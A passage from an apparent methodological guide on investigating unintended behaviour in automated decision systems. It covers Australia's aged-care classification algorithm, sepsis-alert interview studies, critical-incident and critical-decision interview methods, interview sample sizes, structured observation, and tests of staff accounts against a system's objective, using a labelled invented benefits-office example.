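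A changed decision doesn't necessarily show that the rules are faulty, either. If reviewers have to apply the same rules as assessors, they can change a level only by changing the answers. A changed level would then support the department's claim that assessors had recorded something wrongly. The reasons for the 132 changes would therefore be more useful than the total, especially if the department sorted them by illness and by which answer was changed.

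### Tracing a case through the published rules

The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. This should let an outsider apply the rules to someone's answers and see which rule produced the disputed level. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman welcomed the release but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

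In one case in the Ombudsman's report, a family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. To examine that complaint, an outsider would also need the rules of the second algorithm, which sets priority. The October release, as EconoTimes describes it, concerned the first algorithm.

An outsider who knew the priority rules would still need the mother's recorded answers and the length of the queue at her priority to tell why she had waited so long. The algorithm could have ranked her too low, or it could have ranked her correctly in a queue that moved too slowly because of a shortage of funded places or care staff.

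According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026 and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. More than 6,400 people had died while waiting. A low priority from the algorithm could mean that help comes too late, although these deaths do not show that the algorithm made a mistake.

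Families could trace how their own cases were decided if the department gave each person the recorded answers, the points each answer scored and the cut-offs between levels. Assessors could then point to a specific answer or rule, which an official can check more easily than a claim that the result feels wrong.

### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating complaints about the tool, but not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia said at the time that this risked missing the central issue. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and a review process that older people could use.

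In a 104-page report published on 26 October, Anderson concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also wrote that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them.

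Several of his findings concern the department's ability to discover faults:

- The public had no adequate explanation of how answers produced a result, which made the tool a "technological black box".
- The department had made too little use of complaints to detect problems.
- It had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people a plain explanation, a way to seek review and access to the rules behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

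The minister's ratio of 0.44% shows only that the 800 requests were relatively few. If the department had read them together, it could have found out whether they came from people with the same few illnesses. A pattern like that would have been worth investigating even at such a low rate.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so MND Australia's concern was partly justified. Orange City Life writes that many of the outcomes were "inappropriate", but the investigation could support that only for the cases people had brought to it. Anderson's report is strong evidence that the department could not show its system was working properly, but much weaker evidence on whether assessors are right about the funding levels. He called for an independent clinical evaluation.

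The most important of his 10 recommendations was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases to the department.

### The Senate committee and the government's reply

The Senate had begun its own inquiry in November 2025. Its terms of reference, set out in the Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*, cover prices, contributions and financial hardship as well as access to services, so the algorithm was only part of its work.

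The committee's interim report made 19 recommendations and asked for an immediate change in the law to allow a human override at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics. Senators argued that the two algorithms frequently underestimated people's needs. Many people had told the committee this, but an inquiry that invites submissions, like the review process, attracts people with complaints. The committee had no random sample of assessments to judge how often this happened.

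Politicians from several parties had already taken up the issue. Twenty-one members of the federal parliament signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and the opposition's Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. The comparison fits how officials responded to staff, but mistakes are harder to prove in the aged care system. Payslips could show that a Robodebt debt was false, whereas no document records how much care someone needs, so proving that a funding level is wrong requires a qualified person's judgement.

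Rae had defended the system in parliament in February, when Ryan asked whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He said the algorithm did not replace assessors, which workers disputed in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). He was right that assessors still gather the information and write the support plan. But the algorithm makes the final decision on the funding level and the priority, which the complaints were about.

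The department's better argument is that standard rules allocate limited aged care funding consistently and equitably. If assessors could override the algorithm, two people with identical needs could receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. Counsellors in the Polish job centres recorded different obstacles for similar clients, which suggests that this risk is real.

The risk remains without the override, however, because the assessor still chooses the answers. A generous assessor can choose "completely unable" where a stricter one chooses "with some help". Fixed rules guarantee only that identical answers lead to identical results. They also repeat any mistake for everyone it applies to, whereas one assessor's bad judgement affects only that assessor's clients.

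The department could allow overrides within limits. It could require a written reason for each one, publish each organisation's override rate and have a second clinician check a sample. Staff in Allegheny County came to believe that overrides counted against them. To avoid this, the department would have to make clear to assessors that it wanted their reasons in order to improve the rules.

The government's position has shifted since February. In July it announced a procedure for assessors to refer decisions they think are wrong to the department, although Anderson doubted this was enough. On 16 October it announced a stronger review of certain decisions, apparently the same review route for exceptional circumstances that is due to open in January 2027. After the Ombudsman's report, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged hearing that "the assessment system isn't always getting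 it right".

A route for exceptional cases could help someone with motor neurone disease fairly quickly. It would do less for people whose results are only one level too low, because they and their assessors might not see the case as exceptional.

The ministers have also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers draw their cases from complaints, their findings will have the same problem as the 59% figure. A random sample of the 180,000 assessments would include people who never complained and people whose level was too high.

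## How to word the questions and choose whom to ask

The 2023 trial of Australia's aged care tool collected hundreds of comments from assessors, but few concerned wrong results because the questions were mostly about the form. Many interview guides have a similar gap. They cover whether staff trust a system or find it useful, which helps a manager who wants more people to use it. A diagnostic guide covers what the system produced in a particular case, what the person expected, and when the same thing happens again.

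### What two hospitals learned by asking about adoption

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so some hospitals use software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a model called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within four hours. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors the results and phones the emergency physician about patients at high risk.

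For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), researchers interviewed eight nurses and seven physicians for about 35 minutes each. The interview guide had questions about what helped and what got in the way at each step of the process, followed by questions about training, possible improvements and how useful people found the system.

The answers gave useful information about adoption. Nurses trusted the model and liked the app, while physicians trusted the model less and disliked the interruptions. The hospital then stopped requiring nurses to call about a patient if a physician was already treating the patient for sepsis or had clearly ruled it out.

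One physician also described the system's behaviour, saying that every time they ordered blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, a call came an hour later to say that the patient had "tripped positive". Sandhu and colleagues quote the remark under the heading of trust and accuracy, and do not report checking it.

The claim was worth checking because a physician who orders blood cultures already suspects an infection. If the order itself raises the score, the early warning partly reflects that suspicion. The prediction target could be the cause, since some definitions of sepsis count a blood culture order as a sign of suspected infection. Or the order might have no effect on the score, and the two might occur together because very sick patients tend to get both a blood culture and a high score. An interviewer could have asked which patients these were, when the order and the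 call took place, and whether the physician had ever ordered cultures without getting a call.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) is about a similar system, TREWS. The researchers interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States. In the five questions included in the paper, the researchers asked how interviewees would describe TREWS to a coworker, how it had affected their practice, what information they considered when evaluating an alert, whether intelligent systems in diagnosis concerned them, and how they used AI outside medicine.

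Contrary to the researchers' expectations, clinicians could use the model without understanding its calculations. They came to trust it through experience, colleagues' recommendations and contact with the developers. Some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits.

None of the five questions is about an alert that went wrong, and the paper reports no regular fault in the alerts. In a later evaluation at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, and only 38% of the evaluated alerts were for confirmed sepsis. That precision may be acceptable for an early warning, and the simpler rules that hospitals used before were probably less precise. But the other 62% could have clustered among patients with a particular condition, and the clinicians who dismissed those alerts were well placed to notice such a pattern.

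Interviewees could describe a fault when they had one in mind. A physician told Henry and colleagues that the hospital's previous system prompted for another lactate test every time someone opened the patient's chart, even after a clinician had ruled out sepsis. Because the physician specified what the system did and when, someone could check the account in an afternoon.

### Flanagan's critical incident technique

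The psychologist John Flanagan developed a way of collecting such accounts from his work on selecting American aircrews in the Second World War. According to *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research*, the technique can capture how employees interpret their work settings. The method that Flanagan (1954) set out in *The critical incident technique* has five steps:

1. State the general aim of the activity.
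2. Decide which events count as relevant incidents, and who will report them.
3. Collect the incidents in as much detail as possible, while people still remember them well.
4. Sort them into categories that suit the purpose of the study.
5. Interpret and report the results, including any bias that the earlier steps may have introduced.

An event is "critical" if it made a difference to the outcome, even if it was not an emergency. For an automated decision system, the general aim is the objective it was designed to meet, and an incident is a case in which the system's output clearly served or worked against that objective. It helps to ask for both kinds, because interviewers can then compare successes with failures, and staff who like the system also have something to contribute.

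*Critical Incident Technique*, a short guide from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, recommends recording what the person and their colleagues decided and did, and why.

Incidents that staff recall are a poor guide to how a system behaves on an ordinary day. They cannot show how often it fails, because staff may never think a small error is worth mentioning, even if it occurs in every tenth case.

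### Going over one case four times

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, describe a variant of Flanagan's technique with extra questions about what experts notice and how they recognise a typical situation. The method came out of research on fire commanders for the US Army, as Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* explains. An Army report, *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), gives the procedure in detail. The interviewer picks one incident and goes over it several times:

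1. **Account.** The interviewee tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only to clarify something.
2. **Timeline.** They work out the order and length of events, and what the interviewee knew at each point.
3. **Understanding.** The interviewer asks what the interviewee thought was happening, what suggested it, and when that view changed.
4. **Decisions.** For each choice, the interviewer asks what else the interviewee could have done, what a less experienced person might have done, and what would have happened if events had gone differently.

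Klein and MacGregor found that the timeline resolved inconsistencies and brought back details that the first account had left out.

Suppose a caseworker in the invented benefits office says that the system stopped a woman's payment "for no reason".

| Invented example | What the interviewer learns |
|---|---|
| Account | The woman's April payment stopped, although her hours and wage had not changed |
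| Timeline | Her employer paid her on 2 March and 30 March, and the system made its decision on 1 April |
| Understanding | The caseworker suspected a second job until she noticed two equal wages from the same employer |
| Decisions | If the second wage had arrived two days later, she would have expected the payment to continue |

"For no reason" has become a claim that payments stop when two paydays fall in the same calendar month. Someone can test this on other cases, even if the caseworker misremembered some details of this one.

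Klein's team wanted to learn how experts think, whereas here the interviewer wants to learn about the software from them. An interviewer can therefore leave out most of the fourth pass's questions about how the person weighed the options and spend more time on the timeline.

The method works less well for snap judgements. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that experts who recognise a situation at once have difficulty saying which cues they used. A caseworker who "just knew" that a score was wrong may be right but unable to explain why.

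### Ten questions for a diagnostic interview

The guide below draws on both techniques. Its middle questions are versions of the pilots' "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?"

| | Question | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Please tell me, from start to finish, about the last case in which the system's result was not what you expected. | An account in the person's own words |
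| 2 | When was that, and is there a record of it? | A date, which identifies the software version, and a way to check the details |
| 3 | What information went into the system, and who entered it? | The inputs, including any that staff had to interpret |
| 4 | What exactly came out, and when did you see it? | The output itself, separate from its effects |
| 5 | What had you expected, and why? | The standard the person was applying, for comparison with the designed objective |
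| 6 | What did you do next, and how did the case turn out? | Overrides, workarounds and consequences |
| 7 | Has the same thing happened in other cases? Please tell me about one. | The first evidence of a regular pattern |
| 8 | Can you think of a similar case in which the result was what you expected? What was different? | The conditions under which the behaviour occurs |
| 9 | What do people here do when they see this coming? | Workarounds, and colleagues who may know more |
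| 10 | What could we look at that might show that something else explains it? | A test that the account could fail |

Question 8 would have been the most useful to ask the physician who ordered blood cultures. If a call really came "every single time", the physician would have had no counterexample to give. One patient with cultures and no call would have shown that the order alone was not enough to trigger a call.

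Question 10 is hard to answer, and some people will say "nothing". The interviewer can then ask for a prediction: "If we pulled 20 cases like this one, in how many would we see it?" If a caseworker says "all of them" and the behaviour appears in six of the 20, the caseworker is right that it exists but wrong about how common it is.

Some people will have no answer to question 1. The interviewer should then ask about the last case they handled, whatever the result, and go through questions 3 to 5.

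Interviewers should record what a staff member saw separately from how they explain it, so that a mistaken theory about the software does not discredit an accurate observation.

### Three questions rewritten

The first question in this table comes from the TREWS interviews, and the others are invented.

| Original question | Problem | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you have any concerns about the use of intelligent systems in medical diagnosis?" | Invites an opinion about such systems in general | "Please tell me about the last alert you dismissed. What did you see in the patient or the record?" |
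| "Does the system treat part-time workers unfairly?" | Suggests both the group and the verdict | "In what kinds of cases, if any, does the result differ from what you would expect?" |
| "How accurate is the system?" | Asks for a figure that staff have no way of knowing | "Of the last five results you saw, which would you have decided differently, if any?" |

The TREWS question suited a study of clinicians' attitudes, but it is too general to uncover a fault.

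Someone who has seen the problem with four-weekly pay may not think of it when asked a neutral question about "kinds of cases". The interviewer can raise it directly at the end of the interview. Any answer should then be marked as prompted, because agreeing with an interviewer's suggestion is weaker evidence than mentioning the problem unasked.

### How many people to interview

Suppose a share *p* of the staff would report a certain behaviour if interviewed. The probability that *n* people chosen at random all fail to report it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of hearing about it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

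| Share who would report it (*p*) | Interviews needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 15 interviews | Chance with 20 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 79% | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 54% | 64% |
| 2% | 149 | 26% | 33% |

The last two columns use the sample sizes of the two sepsis studies. The studies' real chances of hearing about anything that only one profession could see were lower. If one physician in ten would have mentioned the blood cultures, there was a 52% chance that at least one of seven physicians interviewed would mention them.

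The wording of the questions affects *p*, the chance that an interviewee mentions the behaviour. If 20% of staff have seen it and half of those mention it when asked about particular cases, *p* is 10% and 29 interviews are enough. If a vague question prompts only a quarter of those who have seen it to mention it, *p* falls to 5% and the investigator needs 59. Rewriting the question takes much less work than holding 30 more interviews.

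The formula assumes that the interviewer chooses people at random from a large staff, that their answers are independent, and that the interviewer recognises the behaviour when one person describes it. Real workplaces can require more or fewer interviews than the formula gives. In an office of 40 caseworkers where four would report the problem, 21 interviews are enough for a 95% chance of hearing about it, because the interviewer never picks the same person twice.

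If those four make up one of ten equal teams, interviewing one person from each team is certain to reach one of them, while ten interviews with randomly chosen staff would miss all four about 30% of the time. Interviewing everyone in five randomly chosen teams takes 20 interviews and still misses them half the time.

If none of 29 interviewees reports an unintended behaviour, probably fewer than one in ten staff would report one. The behaviour may still exist, particularly if it is the kind that staff stop noticing.

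In both sepsis studies, the researchers instead stopped at saturation, the point where new interviews produced no new themes. This is reasonable for studying broad themes, and it doesn't require guessing *p* in advance. But a theme such as "accuracy" can be saturated before anyone mentions a particular fault. If one person in ten would report the fault, there is a 73% chance that three interviews in a row won't turn it up.

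An investigator can combine the two approaches by choosing the smallest *p* worth detecting, holding at least the number of interviews that *p* requires, and then continuing to interview any group that is still describing new behaviour.

### Which roles and which shifts

One physician told Sandhu and colleagues that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. The physician could not tell whether the model had failed to flag them or a nurse had not called. Nurses could see the model's rating of every patient but not the patients themselves, and said they sometimes waited for more information before phoning. Finding out why no call came would take both the physician's and the nurses' accounts.

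A good way to choose roles is to follow a case through the organisation and interview someone at each stage, from the person who enters the data to whoever handles complaints. It is easy to miss a stage, even when trying for broad coverage. The TREWS researchers tried to cover different units, but all seven of their nurses came from emergency or critical care, even though the system also ran on the general wards.

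The shifts that interviewees work matter because some system behaviour depends on the time of day. In Koppel's hospital study, the software misread "tomorrow" only when a doctor typed it after midnight, so interviewing only day-shift doctors could have missed the problem.

Managers are not the best people to choose the interviewees. Unit leaders invited the participants in the Sepsis Watch study, and four of the 15 had helped develop the system. The researchers acknowledge this could have made the findings more positive. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service do not always match skill, and that the most capable people may be too busy for an interview or uncomfortable with one. If the manager supplies a full staff list, the interviewer can draw names at random within each role.

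### Confidentiality and the choice of interviewer

Removing names does not necessarily make an interview anonymous. Sandhu and colleagues list each participant's profession, years of experience and role in developing the system. Co-workers could probably recognise the nurse with 30 years' experience who had helped design the system. But the quotations are labelled only by job title, so readers cannot tell what that nurse said. Henry and colleagues did not publish their full transcripts, to reduce the risk of participants being identified.

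Keeping staff anonymous is harder in diagnostic interviews, because a case number that lets an investigator check someone's account can also reveal who handled the case. The investigator can keep the number private, look for the same pattern in cases that other people handled, and show managers the evidence from those cases instead.

The interviewer should explain the limits of confidentiality before asking about workarounds, because they may have to report a current danger to a patient or child. Question 9 is about what "people here" do, so that staff can answer without confessing to anything.

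An interviewer who knows the system can tell when an answer is incomplete, but staff may be less frank with someone connected to it. The two TREWS interviewers were trained research assistants who knew both the system and the hospital. At Duke, one of the researchers did all the interviews. An outsider may hear more criticism but fail to ask, for example, whether the nurse or the model missed a patient. One solution is for an outsider to interview staff while someone who knows the software helps write the questions and reads the notes with names removed.

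### Memory and hindsight

Klein and MacGregor usually looked for incidents from the previous three months. They found that people seemed to remember critical incidents well even after a year or more, because the events were vivid and people had since thought about and discussed them. But discussion can also change a memory, and colleagues who have retold a story many times may end up with the same version.

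The report also describes the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For this reason, question 1 asks for the last unexpected result rather than the worst one, and the guide never asks staff to estimate a rate from memory.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. A screener who learns that a child was later hurt may remember a low score as obviously wrong, even if it seemed reasonable at the time. In the guide, interviewees therefore describe what they expected before saying how the case ended. They may still be thinking of the ending, so a note written on the day is better evidence of what they expected. It also helps to ask for a case where the system gave a surprising result that turned out to be right.

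### Structured observation at an ambulance control centre

Observers have memories and expectations too, so they need rules about what to record. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency dispatch in Wales, shows how to develop them. The control centre receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. A clinician and an experienced allocator work together in 12-hour shifts, searching the list of calls for the few patients who need a specialist critical care team. They send a team to about 15 incidents a day. They had no AI tool for this, and the researchers wanted to find out where one might help.

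The researcher first spent over 50 hours in the workplace, learning its language and procedures, and about as long in meetings and discussions with staff. Then came 22 hours of structured observation over three day shifts and two night shifts.

The researcher spent the first five of those hours developing codes, short labels for recording each event on paper. The first codes separated phone, radio and face-to-face conversations. After an hour, the researcher saw that most exchanges were between the two colleagues and rebuilt the codes around those exchanges, later distinguishing information one had asked for from information the other volunteered. The researcher then looked for events that did not fit the codes, and used the codes for the remaining 17 hours.

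Wilson and colleagues also checked whether their codes measured what they wanted to know. They were interested in how closely the pair kept track of the overall situation, but could only count conversations that did not refer to a particular call. This count would be wrong if the pair discussed a call they were both listening to without identifying it. The researcher found that this was rare, because one nearly always asked whether the other was listening.

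An observer at a child-abuse hotline might count overrides to measure how often screeners disagree with an automated score, but this would miss screeners who disagreed and went along with it. Asking screeners for their opinion before they see the score would catch these cases, although it might also change their decisions.

The Welsh staff spoke to each other or someone else about once every two minutes. The researchers concluded that an AI tool would be most useful at the first of three main steps, when staff decide which calls on the list to open. The hub's manager was available during most of the first five hours to explain anything unclear, which saved time but may have made staff more careful.

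The observer sat where the screens were unreadable, to comply with the ethical approval. That was acceptable for a study of conversation and attention, but someone investigating unintended behaviour has to see the inputs and the output, so they need permission to view the screen. A simple record sheet would have columns for the time, what staff entered, what the system produced, what staff did and what they said about it. The observer should fill in a row for every case, including the uneventful ones, to be able to work out how often odd results occur.

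The sampling formula applies to observed cases as well as to interviews. In the invented benefits office, 180 of the 12,000 decisions made each year (1.5%) are wrong decisions about people paid every four weeks. An observer who watched decisions at random would need to see 199 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. If staff had already suggested in interviews that four-weekly pay was a problem, the observer could watch only those cases, where 30% of decisions are wrong, and would need to see nine for the same chance.

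## How to check a staff account against the designed objective

After the interviews and observation, the investigator in the invented benefits office has a specific claim to check. A caseworker says the system wrongly stops people's payments when two of their four-weekly wages arrive in the same calendar month. Checking this takes four steps:

1. Work out from the documents what the system is for.
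2. Reword the account as a claim that a test could disprove.
3. Choose one or more tests and run them.
4. Classify the result.

The documents come first because an investigator who already knows the test results may read the objective in whatever way fits them.

### Reconstructing the objective

A single document rarely states the whole objective. The investigator needs the law or policy, the specification, and the rules and thresholds in the deployed software. If the system uses a model that learned from data, the investigator also needs the model's prediction target.

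| Invented document | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | The programme supports people whose earnings are low and irregular |
| Specification | Payment stops if monthly income is above $1,200 |
| Staff manual | To turn four-weekly pay into monthly income, multiply by 13 and divide by 12 |
| Program code | Monthly income is the total of all wages received in the previous calendar month |

The specification does not define "monthly income", and the manual and the code define it differently. For example, if a woman earns $1,000 every four weeks, her monthly income under the manual is always $1,083, which is below the limit. Under the code, it is $1,000 in most months but $2,000 in a month with two paydays. The investigator should record this discrepancy and ask the policy's owner which definition applies.

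Prediction targets and thresholds need the same scrutiny. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that some children are at risk but need help other than removal from home. A hotline that investigated only the families most likely to have a child removed could miss these children, and families might start to see the agency as an adversary. Thresholds can be set separately from the rest of the design. In Poland, for example, the boundaries between jobseeker profiles came from quotas.

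Sometimes the documents leave out the point in dispute. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines the tender for a system to match jobseekers with vacancies at the Dutch public employment service. The tender's 17 documents, six of them about the system's requirements, claimed that standardised data would improve match quality but set no measure or minimum level of quality. An investigator looking into a caseworker's complaint about poor matches would therefore find no official standard to compare them with. The tender also covered privacy and security in detail but did not mention discrimination law. That law applies anyway, so an investigator should treat it as a limit on what the system may do.

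### Turning the account into a claim

A testable claim has a condition, an output and a direction. In the benefits office, the condition is that two four-weekly wages arrive in one calendar month, the output is the decision about the next payment, and the direction is that the system wrongly stops payments more often than in other cases. "The system is unfair to people on four-weekly pay" is too vague to test, because almost any result could seem to fit it.

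Accounts from the earlier cases can take the same form.

| Staff account | Condition | Output | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering blood cultures brings a call about sepsis | A physician orders blood cultures | The patient's risk score in the next hour | Rises |
| Feuding parents push up their own score | Parents in a custody dispute report each other again | The family's score | Rises |
| The tool mislabels a cough syrup | A clinician enters that brand | The tool's description of it | Wrongly "antibiotic" |
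| The algorithm underrates people with motor neurone disease | The person has the disease | Funding level | Lower than qualified assessors would choose |

Running the software could settle whether the blood cultures, the custody reports and the syrup have these effects, but not the claim about motor neurone disease, because that claim depends on how much help a person needs.

The investigator should write the claim down and show it to the caseworker before looking at any data, in case the written version has changed what the caseworker meant. Any later sample should exclude the cases the caseworker described, because the claim is based on them and they cannot serve as an independent test of it.

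### Four tests

| Test | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation by hand | Did the software apply the rule correctly in this case? | The rules and the case's inputs |
| Input test | Does changing this input change the output? | A test copy of the system |
| Log query | How often does the pattern occur? | Stored inputs and outputs for many cases |
| Blind re-review | Were the decisions right? | Past case files, and experts with time to judge them |

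Recalculating by hand requires the least effort of these checks for a system with written rules. The investigator works out the woman's case twice, first from the code, which puts her March income at $2,000 and stops the payment, and then from the manual, which puts it at $1,083 and continues the payment. Anyone who recalculated only from the code would have reported that the system was working, just as dividing by 26 a second time would have confirmed every Robodebt debt. A recalculation can also mislead if the investigator applies today's rules to a decision made under an earlier version, or relies on inputs that staff altered. It is rarely practical for a model with hundreds of inputs.

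In an input test, the investigator copies the case into a test version of the system, changes only one input and records the new output.

| Invented input test | March income in the code | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No change: $1,000 on 2 March and $1,000 on 30 March | $2,000 | Stop |
| Second wage moved to 1 April | $1,000 | Continue |
| A single wage of $2,000 on 2 March | $2,000 | Stop |

Moving one payday by two days reverses the decision. The single wage of $2,000 also stops the payment, so the decision depends on the month's total rather than the number of paydays. The caseworker's claim is therefore too broad, because someone who earns $500 every four weeks could have two paydays in a month and still keep the payment.

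An input test shows what changes a score, but not whether the score is right. If raising a patient's age from 40 to 80 raises the predicted risk of a fall, the model may be working correctly. A test that finds race has no effect can also mislead, because the model may still treat one racial group worse through another input, such as postcode, that is closely related to race. Changing one input can also create a case that could never occur, such as a 16-year-old with 20 years of work history, and the output for such a case means little. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so an investigator testing a tool like Penda's AI Consult would need to run each version of the input repeatedly.

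A log query can show how common the pattern is. The invented database has no field for how often people are paid, so the investigator searches for wages from the same employer 28 days apart. This misses some people, such as those whose employer paid early before a public holiday. The investigator can use the query to count how many payments stopped after a month with two paydays, but not to determine which of them should have continued.

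Outcomes in a log can also mislead, partly because many systems record them only for the cases on which staff acted. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a social worker's visit may itself make a child safer. If the visit prevented harm, the log would show a high score followed by no harm, which looks like a false alarm. They also note that hotline staff who work nights or weekends may receive very different calls than other staff do. A difference between two shifts in the log may therefore come from the callers rather than the system.

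In a blind re-review, experts judge past cases without seeing what the system decided. Of the four tests, this one most directly checks whether the decisions were right, but it is usually the most expensive because case files are sensitive and qualified reviewers are scarce. Someone must remove the decision from each file, along with any later letter or note that reveals it. Reviewers should see cases with and without the suspected feature in random order, and should not know which feature is suspected.

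The reviewers also need the reconstructed objective in front of them, or they may judge each case by the policy they would prefer. Having two people review each case separately shows how far the answer depends on the reviewer. This matters because the doctors who rated Penda's records agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. Even reviewers who agree closely may share a mistaken belief.

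### Thirty errors against ten

The investigator in the benefits office draws a random sample of 100 decisions about people on four-weekly pay and another 100 about everyone else. The reviewers find 30 wrong decisions among the four-weekly cases and 10 among the others. A two-proportion test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap:

1. If pay frequency made no difference, the best estimate of the error rate for both groups would be 40 out of 200, or 0.20.
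2. The gap between two samples of this size would then typically vary by about √(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.057. This figure is the standard error.
3. The observed gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Dividing it by the standard error gives a *z* of about 3.5.

A *z* at least this far from zero would come up by chance about once in 2,500 pairs of samples. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 31 percentage points.

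Smaller samples could easily have missed the difference. Six errors in 20 cases and two in 20 are the same error rates, but they give a *z* of only 1.6, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. An investigator who reviewed 20 cases of each kind and found no clear difference would have little reason to tell the caseworker she was wrong.

In the larger review, the reviewers found more errors in the four-weekly cases than chance can readily explain, but this does not establish the cause. People on four-weekly pay might, for example, be more likely to have changing hours, which the system could be handling badly. Grouping the 100 four-weekly cases by number of paydays helps to distinguish the effect of the pay cycle from that of changing hours.

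| Invented four-weekly cases | Decisions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a month with two paydays | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| After any other month | 76 | 9 | 12% |

After ordinary months, the error rate is close to the 10% for everyone else. This result and the input test make the calendar-month total by far the most likely cause.

But 24 cases is more than the pay cycle alone would produce. A person paid every 28 days has two paydays in the same month about once a year, so if decisions are spread evenly, only about eight of 100 should follow such a month. If the investigator learns that the system makes a new decision whenever recorded income changes, that could explain the 24, because decisions would bunch around the months with two paydays. Without an explanation like this, the investigator should suspect that the sample was not random.

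The office's overall error rate is still 11%, although 40 of the 200 decisions reviewed (20%) were wrong. The rate in the sample is higher because four-weekly cases make up half of the sample but only 5% of the caseload.

The calculation assumes that the investigator tested one claim chosen in advance. An investigator who tests 20 features that make no difference has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% significance threshold. The caseworker's account reduces this problem because the investigator can use it to choose which feature to test.

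### Six possible results

| Result | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding fault | The software departs from its specification | Allegheny County's database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count |
| Faithful system with a poor prediction target or rule | The software meets its specification, but the specification does not serve the objective | A model predicted healthcare costs in place of patients' needs |
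| Changed use | People use the output for a purpose it was not designed for | Wisconsin used a care-planning assessment to set foster parents' pay |
| Changed conditions | The system worked until its data or surroundings changed | A hospital changed a blood test that supplied a model's data |
| Intended behaviour that staff dislike | The pattern follows from the objective | Minibus software in South Korea sent passengers on detours |
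| Mistaken account | A test that could have found the pattern does not find it | Some Allegheny staff believed that welfare records still affected the score |

In the blood-test example, from Reinmund and colleagues, a hospital was introducing a system to warn of deteriorating patients when it changed the sensitivity of its test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The new readings didn't match the scale the model was designed for. Staff who said the warnings "used to be better" could have been right, even though a review of cases from before the change would have found nothing wrong.

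How to classify the four-weekly problem depends on how the disagreement between the documents is resolved. If the policy's owner confirms that the manual's definition applies, the developers made a coding error. If the developers were told to count wages by calendar month, the system correctly applies a poor rule. Even if officials chose that rule deliberately, the stopped payments would still be unintended behaviour, as Robodebt's false debts were.

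Some accounts will fit two categories, and others will fit none because there is too little evidence. In Allegheny County, for example, a score fell from 14 to 7 on the same report, and nobody explained why. An investigator should record such a case as unresolved, not as a mistaken account.

### Two published classifications

De Troya and colleagues sort problems by the context that designers left out. They define a "misabstraction" as a representation that omits critical context and causes problems once people use it in the real setting. Their analysis has five elements, which the four-weekly problem can illustrate:

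1. **The frame, or part of the system, where the omission occurs.** Here it is the algorithmic frame, which covers the software and data. The other frames are operational, organisational and institutional.
2. **The missing fact.** Some employers pay every four weeks.
3. **The mismatch between design and use.** The developers imagined one payday a month.
4. **The resulting limitation.** The code adds up wages by calendar month.
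5. **The consequence.** Payments stop, and caseworkers have to deal with the complaints.

This approach is useful for tracing how a mistake in one part of an organisation affects people in another. It is less useful for judging a staff account because it assumes that designers left something out. It has no category for a mistaken account or for a policy that staff dislike, and a simple programming slip fits it poorly. De Troya and colleagues applied it to a system that nobody had built yet, so the consequences they describe are predictions.

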